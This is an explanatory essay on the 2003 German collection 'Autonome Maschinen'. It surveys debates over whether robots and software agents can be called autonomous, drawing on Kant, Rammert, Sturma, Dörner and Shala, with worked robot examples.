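# "Autonome Maschinen" (2003), edited by Thomas Christaller and Josef Wehner

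## The book, its editors and the question it asks

*Autonome Maschinen* (2003), or "Autonomous Machines", is a collection of German essays about what it means to call a robot or a computer program autonomous, and how such machines change human action and social order. The roboticist Thomas Christaller and the sociologist Josef Wehner edited it for Westdeutscher Verlag in Wiesbaden. The illustrated book has 321 pages, and librarians in Karlsruhe have classed it under both computer science and sociology.

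The double label fits the contributors. After the editors' introduction (pages 9 to 35), the philosopher Dieter Sturma writes on persons, artificial intelligence and robotics (pages 38 to 55), and the psychologist Dietrich Dörner writes on autonomy (pages 112 to 136). Werner Rammert, a sociologist of technology at the Technical University of Berlin, contributes "Technik in Aktion" ("Technology in Action") near the end of the book, on pages 289 to 315 according to the reference list in his *Technografie trifft Theorie* (2007). His department also issued the essay as a working paper, *Technik in Aktion* (2003), which opens with a sketch of the dispute to which the book contributed.

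Christaller directed an institute near Bonn, in Sankt Augustin, that had the disputed word in its name, the Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems. It belonged to the GMD, a German research centre for mathematics and computing that became part of the Fraunhofer Society, a large organisation for applied research, in 2001. In 2006 Fraunhofer merged the institute with one for media communication to form what is now Fraunhofer IAIS. Christaller had already written about robots and society with people from outside robotics. *Perspektiven für menschliches Handeln in der zukünftigen Gesellschaft* (Christaller, Decker and colleagues, 2002) examined what robotics might mean for human action in a future society. Sturma was one of its eight authors.

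Wehner came from the sociology of computing. He wrote two earlier books with Rammert and others, a set of case studies on how people take up computers in everyday life (1991) and a book on expert systems, which are programs that store and apply a specialist's knowledge (1998). These collaborations probably explain why some of the contributors appear in "Autonome Maschinen".

### Robots, forecasts and doubts around 2000

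The computer scientist Alois Knoll recalls in *Roboter für Menschen* that, not long before, "robot" had meant either a programmable handling machine without any intelligence or a fictional humanoid far more intelligent than people. The gap between the two looked unbridgeable, but it became less stark after several advances, including a hundredfold increase in the speed of small computers. In *Robotik*, Burgard, Christaller and Knoll use the word more broadly still, for androids, factory and service robots, and even programs that search the web for interesting content. They write that all of these could relieve people of work. Until then this had mostly been physical or dangerous work, but they expected more and more of it to require thinking.

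Rammert lists what was new. A humanoid robot could climb stairs. Service robots moved through rooms on their own, and the newer ones planned their own route to a goal. Teams of four robots played football against each other, where a fixed script would not work because the ball and the opponents keep moving. Some programs prompted a user for a task and passed it to other programs, which negotiated how to divide it. Some systems built a model of their user or drew conclusions from earlier cases. Rammert points out that nobody has fixed the whole course of behaviour of any of these systems beforehand, and that they can all change their own internal state while they run.

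Rammert adopts a working definition from computer science that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings published in 1995. It defines a software agent as a program with autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and sociability. A program that arranges meetings, for example, is autonomous if it works without a person approving each step, and reactive if it notices that a room has become unavailable and looks for another. It is pro-active if it starts looking for a date before anyone tells it to, and sociable if it negotiates the date with the other participants' programs. Several agents that coordinate in this way form a multi-agent system, as do the robots in a football team.

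The definition does not require free will. In Rammert's German version, the first property is only "relative" autonomy, and he grants that computer programs remain algorithms by definition. But the programs have more room for manoeuvre because programmers nest the algorithms and link them more loosely than before. Technical autonomy means that the machine carries out a task, to a greater or lesser degree, without step-by-step instruction.

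Others expected much more. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Rammert counts among the "prophets" of robotics, thought that artificial intelligence would take over the leading role in evolution from humans within a few decades. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by such forecasts. In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", translated into German in 2001, he warned that robots able to copy themselves might one day displace people, and asked whether researchers should abandon some lines of work.

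Philosophers, theologians and sceptical scientists opposed the prophets. According to Rammert, they replied that the computer is stupid, that machines can neither think nor act, and that only human beings have autonomy and the freedom to act otherwise. His examples are the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Joy. Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), fits the description. Joy is an odd choice, because he feared that the machines might turn out to be capable.

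The sceptics' reply resembled a position in sociology. In *Technik und Handeln*, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe a gap between the classical sociological theories, which reserve action for human beings, and a looser way of talking in which software agents and mobile robots are active on people's behalf and will soon do their planning for them. Whether machines can have agency (*Handlungsträgerschaft*), the status of contributing to an action, had become a "hot spot" of the discipline, as Eduard Kaeser put it in *Autonome Artefakte* (2004). Kaeser thinks the deeper challenge is a reversal of the burden of proof. If engineers can reproduce in an artefact whatever makes people human, people have to show what is special about them.

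Kaeser was a teacher, and pupils who handed in work late would tell him that their computer had crashed. He treated this as an excuse, like a broken pencil. The pupils felt wronged, and he gradually understood that they saw themselves and the computer as one working unit and expected him to divide the blame between them. Kaeser does not conclude that the computer is a moral subject. Still, if teenagers divide blame this way, the question of what a machine contributes to an action matters outside academia too.

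Rammert is impatient with the sceptics. He says engineers and ordinary users already know that machines do not act as people do, and don't need philosophers to lecture them about "category mistakes" when they call a machine autonomous. He doubts that drawing a line between humans and technology helps anyone understand the new machines, or that it offers any criterion for designing them other than a ban.

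In *Die Autonomie des Menschen und der Maschine*, a philosophy thesis from Karlsruhe, Erduana Shala (2014) cites a robotics handbook's prediction, made almost in passing, that autonomous robots will take over much of the care of old people. The prediction leaves unclear what the robots' autonomy has to do with care, and whether they are autonomous in the way a nurse is. Shala suspects that people who use the word this way may be inferring an ability from outward behaviour, or crediting the machine with more than it can do. Nobody objects, she notes, to saying that a machine "weaves" or "bakes", but words for mental, social or moral capacities, such as "autonomous", are more open to dispute.

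### Why "autonomous machine" looks like a contradiction

Rammert himself concedes that, strictly speaking, the phrase contradicts itself. The problem starts with the history of the word "autonomy", which joins the Greek words for "self" and "law". In the fifth century BC it was a political term. Shala recounts that city-states that demanded autonomy wanted independence from other powers. Sophocles already applied the word to a person in *Antigone*, where the chorus tells the heroine that she is going to her death because she lived by her own law.

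Immanuel Kant made autonomy a property of the will. Rammert summarizes Kantian autonomy as freedom from external constraint together with the capacity of a free will to follow only those moral laws it has given itself. To test such a law, Kant asks whether the principle behind an act could hold as a law for everyone. One of his examples is a man who needs money and borrows it with a promise to repay, knowing that he cannot. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and the principle would destroy the practice it depends on. A man who refrains for this reason follows a law that comes from his own reason. If he refrains only because he fears the consequences, he takes his law from something outside his reason, which Kant calls heteronomy.

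By this standard, much human behaviour is heteronomous, and a machine seems unable to be autonomous because its purposes come from whoever built or bought it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant writes dismissively of the "freedom" of a turnspit, a clockwork device that rotates roasting meat. Once wound up, it too moves on its own. Working unattended, which is most of what engineers mean by autonomy, therefore does not make a machine any more autonomous in Kant's sense.

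Rammert cites two classical definitions of a machine that widen the gap. The engineer Franz Reuleaux made compulsion central in a treatise of 1875, defining a machine as an arrangement of solid parts that compels the forces of nature to do work through definite motions. He thought of a machine as a chain of paired parts, each allowing its neighbour only one path, as a nut lets a bolt move only along its thread.

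The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster described machines by their behaviour rather than their parts. His "trivial machine" always gives the same output *y* for the same input *x*, or *y = f(x)*, just as the same key always prints the same letter. Rammert takes this as the model of a fully determined system, the opposite extreme from free will.

Von Foerster also described non-trivial machines, which Rammert's brief reference leaves out. These have an internal state *z*, which can change at every step. Both the output, *y = f(x, z)*, and the next state, *z′ = g(x, z)*, depend on the input *x* and the current state. For example, a key might print A while the machine is in state 1 and B while it is in state 2, and flip the state each time someone presses it. The same input then gives A, then B, then A again. This pattern is easy to guess, but with more keys and states, an observer who sees only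 inputs and outputs soon has no practical way of working out the rule and predicting the output, even though the machine is still fully determined.

The robots and agents of 2003 were machines of this second sort, because their stored past affected what they did next. Rammert says such systems give an impression of relative autonomy although they are programmed combinations of determined parts. This distinguishes them from a drill or a typewriter. But their unpredictability brings them no closer to autonomy in Kant's sense, since a thrown die is also unpredictable and does not give itself laws.

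Some cyberneticians set a requirement for autonomy that has nothing to do with morality. In *Autonomie in Biologie und Technik*, von Goldammer and Paul (1995) distinguish two boundaries that never coincide. One separates a system from its surroundings, which lets an observer speak of inputs and outputs. An autonomous system forms the other through the closure of its own operations. If that is right, a more complicated rule from input to output would not make a machine autonomous, however many internal states the rule had.

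Engineers mostly carried on without settling any of this. Writing a decade or more after the book, the computer scientist Kreowski still complained that people who discuss autonomous technical systems largely ignore what the humanities and social sciences mean by autonomy. Engineers like to cite living things as their model instead. He found this analogy superficial because the behaviour may look alike while the mechanisms behind it have little or nothing in common.

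The French thinker Jacques Ellul used the word "autonomous" in another sense. In *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964), he argued that technology as a whole had become autonomous. He meant that it grows by its own momentum, because each technical solution creates problems that call for further technical solutions, and nobody is in a position to steer the process. Ellul's claim is about a civilisation, so it doesn't depend on whether individual machines can operate without supervision. Rammert considers the idea of technology as fate a misjudgement, because it grants technology too much autonomy from the start. He also criticises the opposite habit of assigning all autonomy to people or to society, which leads them to overestimate how well they can control technical systems.

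Rammert's solution is to treat Kant's free will and the fully determined machine as two ends of a scale with many positions between them. He argues that complete independence is hard to imagine even for humans, because what people do always depends on earlier actions and on what others do. Machines have moved some way from the determined end. If the term "autonomous machines" refers neither to free human will nor to Ellul's runaway technology, Rammert writes, someone has to find out more exactly what engineers and theorists of technology can mean by it.

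## Christaller's view of machine autonomy

Christaller and Wehner's joint introduction, "Autonomie der Maschinen", describes a dilemma in using the word "autonomy" for both people and machines. By Shala's account, one can either simplify the meaning of human autonomy until it also fits machine behaviour, or keep the full meaning and credit machines with abilities they cannot have, because they lack consciousness, mental states and any grasp of meaning. A program that arranges meetings is autonomous in the simplified sense because it finds a date unaided, but a secretary's autonomy would then amount to no more than that. To be autonomous in the full sense, the program would also have to be able to decide that the meeting was a waste of time and refuse to arrange it for that reason.

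Christaller and Wehner argue that machines are not autonomous in the full sense. They write that a program's apparent decisions result from earlier choices by its developers, who had to pick problems that might be interesting to handle with a computer. Machines also don't take part in relationships based on shared meaning. The argument about developers is weaker than it looks, because an employee also works on problems that somebody else picked, and we don't conclude from this that she lacks autonomy. The argument about meaning is stronger, because the employee understands what the problem is and why someone wants it solved.

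In the introduction, Christaller and Wehner argue that the social changes people often attribute to new technology also express decisions and aims, which take shape in computer technology and then feed back into society. Suppose a hospital decides that its nurses spend too much time carrying things. A firm builds a transport robot, the hospital clears its corridors for it, and a few years later people say that robots have changed nursing. On Christaller and Wehner's account, the hospital's decision is also part of the explanation.

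They also describe a view of technology as mainly enhancing abilities people already have, such as thinking, communication and mobility. In this view, people are conscious, free and unpredictable, whereas technology has to function, which means repeating its assigned processes exactly. That contrast fits a loom better than a football robot, which cannot follow a fixed script. Christaller knew such robots well as the spokesman of a German research programme on teams of mobile robots in changing surroundings.

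In their study of robotics and human action, Christaller, Sturma and others instead draw the line at setting purposes. Shala quotes a sentence in which they insist that, in robotics, this competence must stay with persons. The machine can still choose the means. A transport robot may pick its own route, but the hospital decides that it carries meals. This technical autonomy requires neither a conscious machine nor a simplified idea of human autonomy, and it probably comes closest to resolving the editors' dilemma.

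Some engineers define autonomy more strictly. In a 1992 conversation that Shala also quotes, Tim Smithers distinguished automatic systems, which regulate themselves by laws someone has built into them, as a thermostat does, from autonomous systems, which develop those laws themselves. By this standard, a robot that picks its route by fixed rules is only automatic. Shala accepts the distinction but points out that someone still built the autonomous system for a purpose. An industrial robot might improve its own functions until its operators could no longer follow them, but it would not turn itself into a service robot.

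When operators cannot follow what a robot does, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for the results. Shala refers to the study on this question and then gives her own answer. She argues that when people seem to have lost control of a machine, either they don't understand it well enough or somebody else controls it and so has power over its users too. When nobody can see how a machine works, she wants people to set its purpose and declare openly that it is autonomous, and to what degree. Such a declaration tells a nurse how autonomous the robot she works with is, but it doesn't settle who is liable if the robot knocks over a patient.

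### One robot and a person in its way

Burgard, Christaller and their colleagues come closer to a working definition in their handbook chapter. They describe robotics as the discipline that combines artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the design of moving parts in one technical system. The system should be able to carry out complex actions autonomously in different environments to handle objects for a purpose. Working in different environments is the demanding part. A welding robot in a car factory, by contrast, can repeat its movements because the factory delivers each car body to the same spot.

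The meaning of "autonomous" shifts even within this chapter. Burgard and colleagues write that Honda's humanoid robot can walk and climb stairs autonomously, although an operator controls it. In a photo caption, they describe a Honda prototype as not autonomous. Both descriptions can be true if the word applies to single functions, because the robot manages its own steps while the operator tells it where to go. Shala found the same loose usage in a robotics magazine, whose contributors applied the word both to whole robots and to navigation or some other function.

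According to the chapter, a robot needs several things before it can manage by itself. One is a lasting source of energy, which the three authors consider an obvious precondition of "true autonomy" and which humanoid robots lacked. Another is a fast connection between sensors and motors. One of their examples is Rhino, a wheeled robot at the University of Bonn that used ultrasonic sensors and two cameras to find its way around offices. It might be rolling along a corridor at half a metre per second when someone steps out of a doorway.

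The robot first has to sense the person. An ultrasonic sensor sends out a pulse of sound, and the echo returns after six milliseconds. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so the pulse has covered about two metres there and back, and the person is one metre away. The cameras give the direction. Many mobile robots also count the turns of their wheels to estimate how far they have moved. The robot has to combine these measurements, although the instruments work on different principles and their readings may conflict.

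The robot then has to choose a behaviour, such as braking or steering around the person. It has two seconds before it hits them, so a program that takes three seconds to find the best route is no help. Once the robot brakes or turns, it is in a different place, and the person has probably seen it coming and moved as well. The last echo no longer describes the corridor, so the robot has to sense, choose and act again.

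Burgard and colleagues call making this cycle fast enough a special challenge, because the robot has to carry its own computer, which has limited power. The cycle is also the best reason for calling such a robot autonomous. No programmer could have written its path in advance, because the path depends on what the person does, which depends partly on what the robot has just done.

To reach the right office, Rhino needs a plan as well as quick reactions. The chapter explains planning through the example of robots that assemble objects from parts. The planning program divides the task into smaller goals and checks the preconditions of each one, such as whether the arm can reach the next part and whether the half-finished object is in the right position to receive it. It works through these steps in a model before any motor moves. Sigmund Freud called thinking a *Probehandeln*, a trial action,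 and the word fits this planning because mistakes that might break something on the assembly line only waste some computing time in the model.

A trial of this kind is only as good as the model. The first planners, from the early 1970s, stacked toy blocks in a world where the start and the goal were completely specified. Later simulation systems planned real movements, but only for static surroundings described in advance, which rules out a corridor with people in it. Burgard and colleagues therefore call for a balance between planning and reacting in factory robots that must respond in time. Rhino, for example, could plan its route to the office and react to anyone who steps into its path.

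### Intelligence, bodies and other people

Christaller explained why artificial intelligence needs robots in "Die Vermenschlichung der Maschine" ("The Humanisation of the Machine"), a lecture he gave in Stuttgart in July 2002. It appears in *Die Zukunft des Menschen* ("The Future of Human Beings", 2002), congress proceedings from the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung in Baden-Württemberg. He had just returned from Japan, where he had helped to organise the first contest for humanoid robots. The lecture is more about intelligence than autonomy, but it shows what he thought the machines of the time lacked.

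Christaller took his opponents' position from a textbook by Matthew Ginsberg, who defined artificial intelligence as the enterprise of constructing intelligent artefacts. Ginsberg compared this with building aeroplanes. Engineers learned to fly once they had worked out which features of birds they could ignore, such as laying eggs and building nests, and AI researchers could likewise ignore human features unrelated to intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, had gone further and ignored the brain. The same program runs on computers with quite different chips, so a programmer can disregard the hardware. If the brain is the hardware of human intelligence, researchers can disregard it too.

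Christaller objected that nobody has ever observed natural intelligence apart from a living body. This alone proves little, since, as Ginsberg points out, people could once have said much the same about flying. Christaller's better argument is about why intelligence evolved.

Christaller's hypothesis was that what we ordinarily call intelligence is the ability to predict human behaviour well. He named two pressures that make it harder to foresee what a companion will do next. First, animals like us acquired more and more possible behaviours, and the genes came to fix only a disposition towards many of them. People everywhere greet each other, for example, but they may shake hands, embrace or kneel. Second, our ancestors came to live in groups in which it matters who the other individual is. Ants and bees only need to recognise whether another insect belongs to the colony, so Christaller did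 not accept ant-like robots as examples of social intelligence.

Christaller asked his audience to imagine cooking with a partner. Most people can picture what the partner will do, what they are good at, and how they will behave when something goes wrong. He added that about 60 per cent of everyday conversation is gossip, in which people exchange such knowledge about others who are not there. He also cited Karl Grammer, who had studied kindergarten children for about twelve years and concluded that they try above all to make their surroundings predictable. Christaller therefore thought it had been a great mistake to treat chess as the height of human intelligence and overlook what children learn in kindergarten.

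Rhino, the robot in the corridor, uses echoes to measure its distance from an obstacle. A human colleague would also see that the obstacle is a person carrying a full tray, who will not jump aside. The roboticist Sebastian Thrun, whom Shala cites, argued in 2004 that robots working near people need an especially high degree of autonomy, partly because robots find it harder to predict people than people do to predict robots. If Christaller's hypothesis is right, sharing a corridor with people takes more of what we call intelligence than playing chess does.

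Christaller concluded that research had reached a dead end by treating intelligence purely as a software problem for many years. Robots could supply the missing physical basis, but their builders were only at the beginning. Honda's humanoid Asimo walked at 20 centimetres per second, and at many shows someone seemed to be steering it remotely. Cog, a humanoid torso at MIT, was supposed to learn by watching people, but its builders still had to program every movement carefully. Christaller thought Kurzweil's forecasts were wrong because Kurzweil confused the development of technology with that of biological systems.

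How far one accepts Christaller's view depends on how one defines intelligence. He rejected pure software as a route to intelligence "as we understand it in people", by which he meant predicting the people one lives with. Someone who counts chess or mathematics as intelligence has no reason to consider software a dead end. His remarks on gossip also weaken his case, because they show how much people learn about others from words alone, including about people they have never met. A program without a body might be able to learn from words too.

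### Replies from Ritter and Weizenbaum

The Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung in Baden-Württemberg printed two commentaries with the lecture. Helge Ritter, who worked on neural computing at Bielefeld, mostly supported Christaller, who also held a chair there. Ritter argued that artificial intelligence researchers had reversed the order of evolution by starting with chess and logic and only later reaching seeing and walking. Nerve cells appeared about 500 million years ago, primates that know one another as individuals about 30 million years ago, and language perhaps 300,000 years ago. The earliest written evidence of chess dates from around AD 500. Seeing and walking developed over most of this history, and Ritter took this as a sign of how hard they are, even though people do them effortlessly.

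He credited the roboticist Rodney Brooks with the solution. Brooks's insect-like robots of the early 1990s coordinated their legs through linked reflexes, which worked much better than logical rules. This result is consistent with Christaller's view and with the cycle of sensing and moving in the corridor.

Ritter then made a prediction that Christaller had not. He expected robots to develop by laws similar to those that govern biological species, only faster and with markets as their habitat. A robot that cleans pipes already resembled a mole and needed little intelligence, because a pipe is a monotonous environment. Sony's robot dogs had to respond pleasantly to people. He expected human demands to shape the further development of these products more than anything else. This is hard to reconcile with Christaller's complaint that Kurzweil mixes up technology and biology. But the lecture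 offers an answer, because Christaller held that intelligence arose from the pressure of living with others of one's own kind, and customers exert no such pressure on a pipe-cleaning robot. Ritter's robots would become well adapted to purposes that people set for them, which is still heteronomy in Kant's sense.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the conversation program ELIZA in 1966, was the second commentator. He had criticised the language of his field since the 1970s. Shala recounts his argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that most people understand computers only through metaphors. For instance, they hear that a computer can carry out any "effective procedure", a technical term for instructions that someone can follow mechanically. People, nature and society also have procedures that are effective in some other sense, so the public concludes that a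 computer can imitate all of them. Eventually, people take understanding a thing to mean being able to write a program for it. Weizenbaum had seen how easily people misunderstand computers when even some psychiatrists took ELIZA, which he had written to demonstrate language processing, for automated psychotherapy.

The editors' dilemma over "autonomy" is similar to Weizenbaum's worry about taking metaphors literally, so he and Christaller largely agree on this point. Christaller's hypothesis about intelligence is more vulnerable to this criticism. If intelligence is the ability to predict what people will do, then a program that predicts shoppers' behaviour well enough is intelligent, and Weizenbaum would presumably have called that another metaphor taken literally. Christaller can reply that he was describing how intelligence arose in living bodies, but he would then need to say what a machine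 must have besides good predictions to be intelligent.

### Autonomy as closure

Von Goldammer and Paul's requirement that an autonomous system be closed raises a more basic difficulty, although they wrote several years before the lecture and the book. They took the requirement from the biologist Francisco Varela, who held that one must describe a closed system without inputs and outputs. Such a system can still take in energy and matter. Energy constantly flows through a living thing, and a cell takes in nutrients, but the cell also produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Signals from outside become information only within the system that receives them.

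Their example is a robot that fastens screws in a car factory. An observer can easily tell the robot from its surroundings, the screws and the car body. For the robot itself, they argue, there are no surroundings, because the screws and their path from the shelf to the car are parts of its program. A robot capable of cognition would have to distinguish itself from its surroundings on its own, at least to avoid unscrewing itself. They knew of no such robot and did not think adding neural networks would produce one.

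The example does not apply to Christaller's kind of robot, because the person in the corridor is not part of Rhino's program and Rhino has to sense what is actually there. The thesis behind the example still applies. Von Goldammer and Paul consider closure incompatible with feedback as Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, understood it, and Rhino's cycle in the corridor is feedback, since echoes go in and commands to the wheels come out. Engineers also decided what Rhino treats as an obstacle. They could similarly keep the factory robot from dismantling itself by giving it a list of its own screws and forbidding it to touch them, but they would then have drawn the boundary for it.

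Christaller partly agrees, since he too ties natural intelligence to living bodies. But he hopes that a physical body, sensors and motors will bring machines closer to intelligence, whereas von Goldammer and Paul think that a system of inputs and outputs is fundamentally the wrong kind of system. A practical weakness of their standard, which they admit, is that classical mathematics cannot formally describe a closed system. Without such a description, an engineer can neither design a robot to be closed nor test whether it is, and can only test its behaviour, such as whether it gets down a corridor without hitting anyone.

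## Persons, motives and bodies: what a machine would need to be autonomous

Nobody can yet test a robot for closure, but a robot may lack other things that an autonomous person has. In *Autonome Maschinen*, Sturma concentrated on reasons and Dörner on how living things and other systems govern themselves. Barbara Becker, who wrote on the philosophy of artificial intelligence, focused on the body. Rammert would probably say that they were asking the wrong question, because he wants to get "beyond autonomy and control".

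### Sturma: acting for reasons

A nurse on the night shift is hungry and would like to go to the canteen. She stays because the patient beside her might fall if he gets up alone. Her hunger is a cause that pulls her one way, whereas the risk to the patient is a reason, which she can weigh and act on. Sturma's argument, which Shala quotes and criticises, depends on this difference. It runs roughly as follows:

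1. A being acts autonomously only if it applies a law that it has in mind. Behaving in accordance with a law is not enough.
2. To do this, it must be open to reasons. It must be able to set its inclinations aside, and to generalise, draw distinctions and act on the strength of reasons. Sturma calls self-conscious beings that can do this persons.
3. Autonomy in this literal sense takes consciousness, intelligence, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something), a will, reflection, and the ability to decide and act.
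4. Computers process symbols by their form, which gives them neither an understanding of meaning nor the ability to refer to themselves.
5. Computers and robots of this kind are therefore not persons, and they have only "as-if" autonomy.

The first two premises already exclude many things. A stone falls according to a law of nature but does not apply that law. The nurse applies a rule, perhaps that nobody should leave a patient who might fall, and she can see that the rule matters less when the patient is asleep behind a bed rail. An engineer could program an alarm with the same rule and exception, but then the engineer would have drawn the distinction.

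Sturma grants machines some of what is on the list. He places them in the "logical space of reasons", where they carry out formal steps. A scheduling program can work out that Tuesday is impossible because the room is taken, which is part of what people do with reasons. In his view, the program still doesn't understand what a meeting is.

Shala supports the fourth premise with John Searle's Chinese Room. Someone who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for handling Chinese characters and passes out answers that convince a reader outside, yet understands nothing. Searle holds that processes in the brain cause understanding. Shala sees a weakness here, because biochemists might one day explain those processes, and she calls his argument a play for time against their research. If they succeeded, engineers might be able to build something that works the same way. The fourth premise is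 therefore a claim about symbol-processing programs and leaves open what other machines could do.

Sturma also distinguishes a "weak" description of a form of life from a "dense" one. The weak description contains only data that an outside observer can collect, such as how long the nurse stayed in the room. The dense one includes what only those who share that form of life have access to, such as what it means to be responsible for someone. Shala accepts this distinction, but it is awkward for Sturma. If outside observation can't establish that a machine is a person, it can't rule that out either, so his confidence about machines has to rest on how engineers build them.

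Sturma writes that persons need not belong to the species *Homo sapiens*, although we have so far met them only in human form. A system that met Sturma's conditions for personhood could rightly be called a person. For Kant, things have only relative worth, as means, while persons are ends in themselves and nobody may use them merely as means. A hospital whose robot met Sturma's conditions could then no longer treat it simply as equipment.

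In *Autonomie*, an entry in a handbook on human-machine interaction, Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019) argues that personal and moral autonomy presuppose a self that demands respect and consideration. Technical systems cannot have these kinds of autonomy as long as people do not recognise them as persons. For Sturma, by contrast, a system qualifies as a person by having certain abilities. If autonomy depended on recognition, people could deny it to a machine that had every ability on Sturma's list just by refusing to recognise the machine as a person. That seems a good reason to put abilities first, as Sturma does.

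Shala doubts that he needs the further claim that personal life requires a specific kind of body, since his definition of autonomy works without it. This seems right, because the abilities in the second premise are described without reference to a body. She also argues that he excludes machines from the start, because no machine could qualify if a person develops only through a human being's experience of self and world. But the sentence she cites describes how human individuals normally develop into persons under normal biological and social conditions. It does not rule out becoming a person in another way.

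### Dörner: needs and motives

Shala cites Dörner's chapter "Autonomie" among works that treat autonomy as a way in which systems and living things exist. She quotes another, by Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), who describe an attempt to understand life and cognition as expressions of the autonomy of certain material systems. She thinks this idea of autonomy has nothing in common with Kant's and cannot do justice to people, who also understand themselves as rational beings.

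Dörner had set out a mechanism for such a system in an earlier book, *Bauplan für eine Seele* ("Blueprint for a Soul", 1999). It describes PSI, a model of the mind that he and his colleagues in Bamberg also ran as a computer simulation. Each need in PSI works like a leaking tank, and the strength of the need is the gap between the tank's current level and its set point. PSI has tanks for energy and water, and also for certainty (being able to predict what will happen), competence (being able to bring things about) and contact with others.

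When a need arises, the agent forms a motive to satisfy it. Several motives usually compete, and the agent pursues the one with the best combination of urgency and expected success. In a simple version, urgency is how far the need is from being satisfied, expected success is a probability, and the strength of the motive is the product of the two.

Suppose a robot built on this plan is in an unfamiliar building. All the numbers here are invented.

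| Time | Motive | Urgency | Expected success | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Recharge | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10:00 | Explore (certainty) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 10:10 | Recharge | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 10:10 | Explore (certainty) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

At ten o'clock the battery is at 40 per cent, which leaves a gap of 0.60. The robot's need for charge is greater than its need for certainty, but it has no location for a charger, so it explores. Ten minutes later it has detected a charger at the end of a corridor. Its need for certainty has shrunk because it has more information about the building, and its chance of recharging has gone up, so it drives to the charger.

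Dörner adds a threshold that favours the motive the agent is already pursuing. If the threshold is 0.10 in this example, recharging must exceed 0.37 rather than 0.27 at ten past ten, and it easily does. Without a threshold, the robot could go back and forth along the corridor between two nearly equal motives until its battery was flat.

Nobody tells this robot what to do next. Its goals change with its condition and with what it has learned, whereas a transport robot only picks a route to a destination someone else has entered. But the needs in the example are numbers, and nothing in the calculation shows that the robot feels anything when they are large. Sturma lists consciousness among the requirements, but this mechanism can choose between motives without it.

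### Becker: a body that depends on the world

Becker and Weber (2015) cite Becker's chapter, "Zwischen Autonomie und Heteronomie" ("Between Autonomy and Heteronomy"), in their essay *Verkörperte Kognition und die Unbestimmtheit der Welt*, written around 2005. They cite it for the criticism, which Christaller shared, that classical research on cognition left out the body. Other critics objected to the picture of an isolated subject facing an outside world. They argued that people are always already involved with the world and cannot separate their thinking from their situation.

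Many roboticists responded by giving their programs a body. Becker and Weber distinguish weak and strong versions of this approach. In the weak version, engineers fit the robot's sensors and motors into a fixed control system. In the strong version, the robot also perceives its own body and changes along with its surroundings. Kerstin Dautenhahn and Christaller argued in 1997 that a robot needs to develop an image of its own body before it can act and think as an embodied being. Other supporters of strong embodiment hoped for hardware that could repair, reproduce and adapt itself.

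If they are right, depending on one's surroundings does not count against autonomy, because living bodies depend on theirs all the time. This conflicts with the idea of closure. For von Goldammer and Paul, an autonomous system forms its own boundary, while Becker and Weber point to immunologists who no longer assume a sharp line between the inside and outside of a body. If there is no sharp line, it is harder to say which needs are the system's own.

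Strongly embodied robots were still a hope when Becker and Weber wrote. In 2000, a paper in *Nature* by Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack had raised expectations of self-evolving robots, but little had been heard about them since. Becker and Weber also noticed that engineers under pressure to deliver working systems often went back to central control and internal models of the world, which the new approach was supposed to replace.

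### The robot that looks for a charger

A hospital's transport robot runs low on battery between deliveries and goes to find a charging station. Is it acting on its own need or its builder's purpose?

A robot needs only simple machinery to recharge itself. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises", each controlled by two electronic valves, that could steer towards the light in a hutch and recharge there. So whether a robot is autonomous has to depend on why it looks for the charger and what else it can do.

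As with Honda's humanoid, the word "autonomous" may fit only some of the robot's functions. The robot depends on the socket for energy, but it finds the socket autonomously, provided that no bed is blocking it. Gottschalk-Mazouz points out that people usually leave such conditions unstated.

If a robot follows a fixed rule, such as driving to the charger whenever its battery falls below 20 per cent, it reacts much as a fire door reacts to smoke, and there is little reason to speak of its own need. In a PSI robot, recharging competes with other motives and sometimes has to wait. Someone who follows Dörner could call this the robot's own need, since the gap between the actual charge and the set point arises in the robot, and its own estimates determine how it responds. The builder's choice of the set point does not rule this out, since people did not choose to get hungry either.

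For Sturma, the low battery is only a cause. Gottschalk-Mazouz describes human autonomy as the combined ability to find out something about oneself, judge it, and change it if necessary. The robot measures its charge and changes what it is doing, but it does not judge whether recharging is the right thing to want, whereas a hungry person can choose to fast or even go on hunger strike.

Suppose the robot has to deliver blood for an operation and carries on until its battery is empty. A PSI robot might do this because the delivery scored 0.60 and recharging 0.52. The nurse who skips her meal can explain why the patient matters more, and she can reconsider if a colleague objects. Sturma and a follower of Dörner would disagree mainly about this difference. The follower would have to show that weighing reasons is a richer form of weighing motives. The calculation above doesn't show this, because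 the robot has no way to question whether its numbers are right.

An animal that finds no food eventually dies, whereas a robot with a flat battery stops until someone recharges it and then works as before. Strong embodiment requires a body that maintains itself. By that standard, the robot has much less at stake than the animal, even if the same mechanism drives both.

Still, the robot's need is compatible with the builder's purpose. The robot can have a need of its own in Dörner's sense while its search for the charger serves the hospital. A cart horse, for example, gets hungry on its own account, even though the carter feeds it because he wants the cart pulled. Having such a need would not make the robot autonomous in Sturma's sense.

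### Shala: autonomy that people ascribe

Shala gives the hospital's purpose the greater weight. She concludes that a machine is autonomous as a means to an end and not as an end in itself. In her view, people are autonomous because they are human, while a machine becomes autonomous only when people have ascribed autonomy to it and have built it to meet the criteria for doing so. Without the second condition, calling any machine autonomous would make it so.

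She also distinguishes two kinds of human autonomy. "Quantitative" autonomy is the range of things a person can do, and "qualitative" autonomy is moral. The transport robot gives the nurse more quantitative autonomy because she can do something else while it carries the meals, although people gradually lose the skills they hand over to machines. The robot does not change her moral autonomy.

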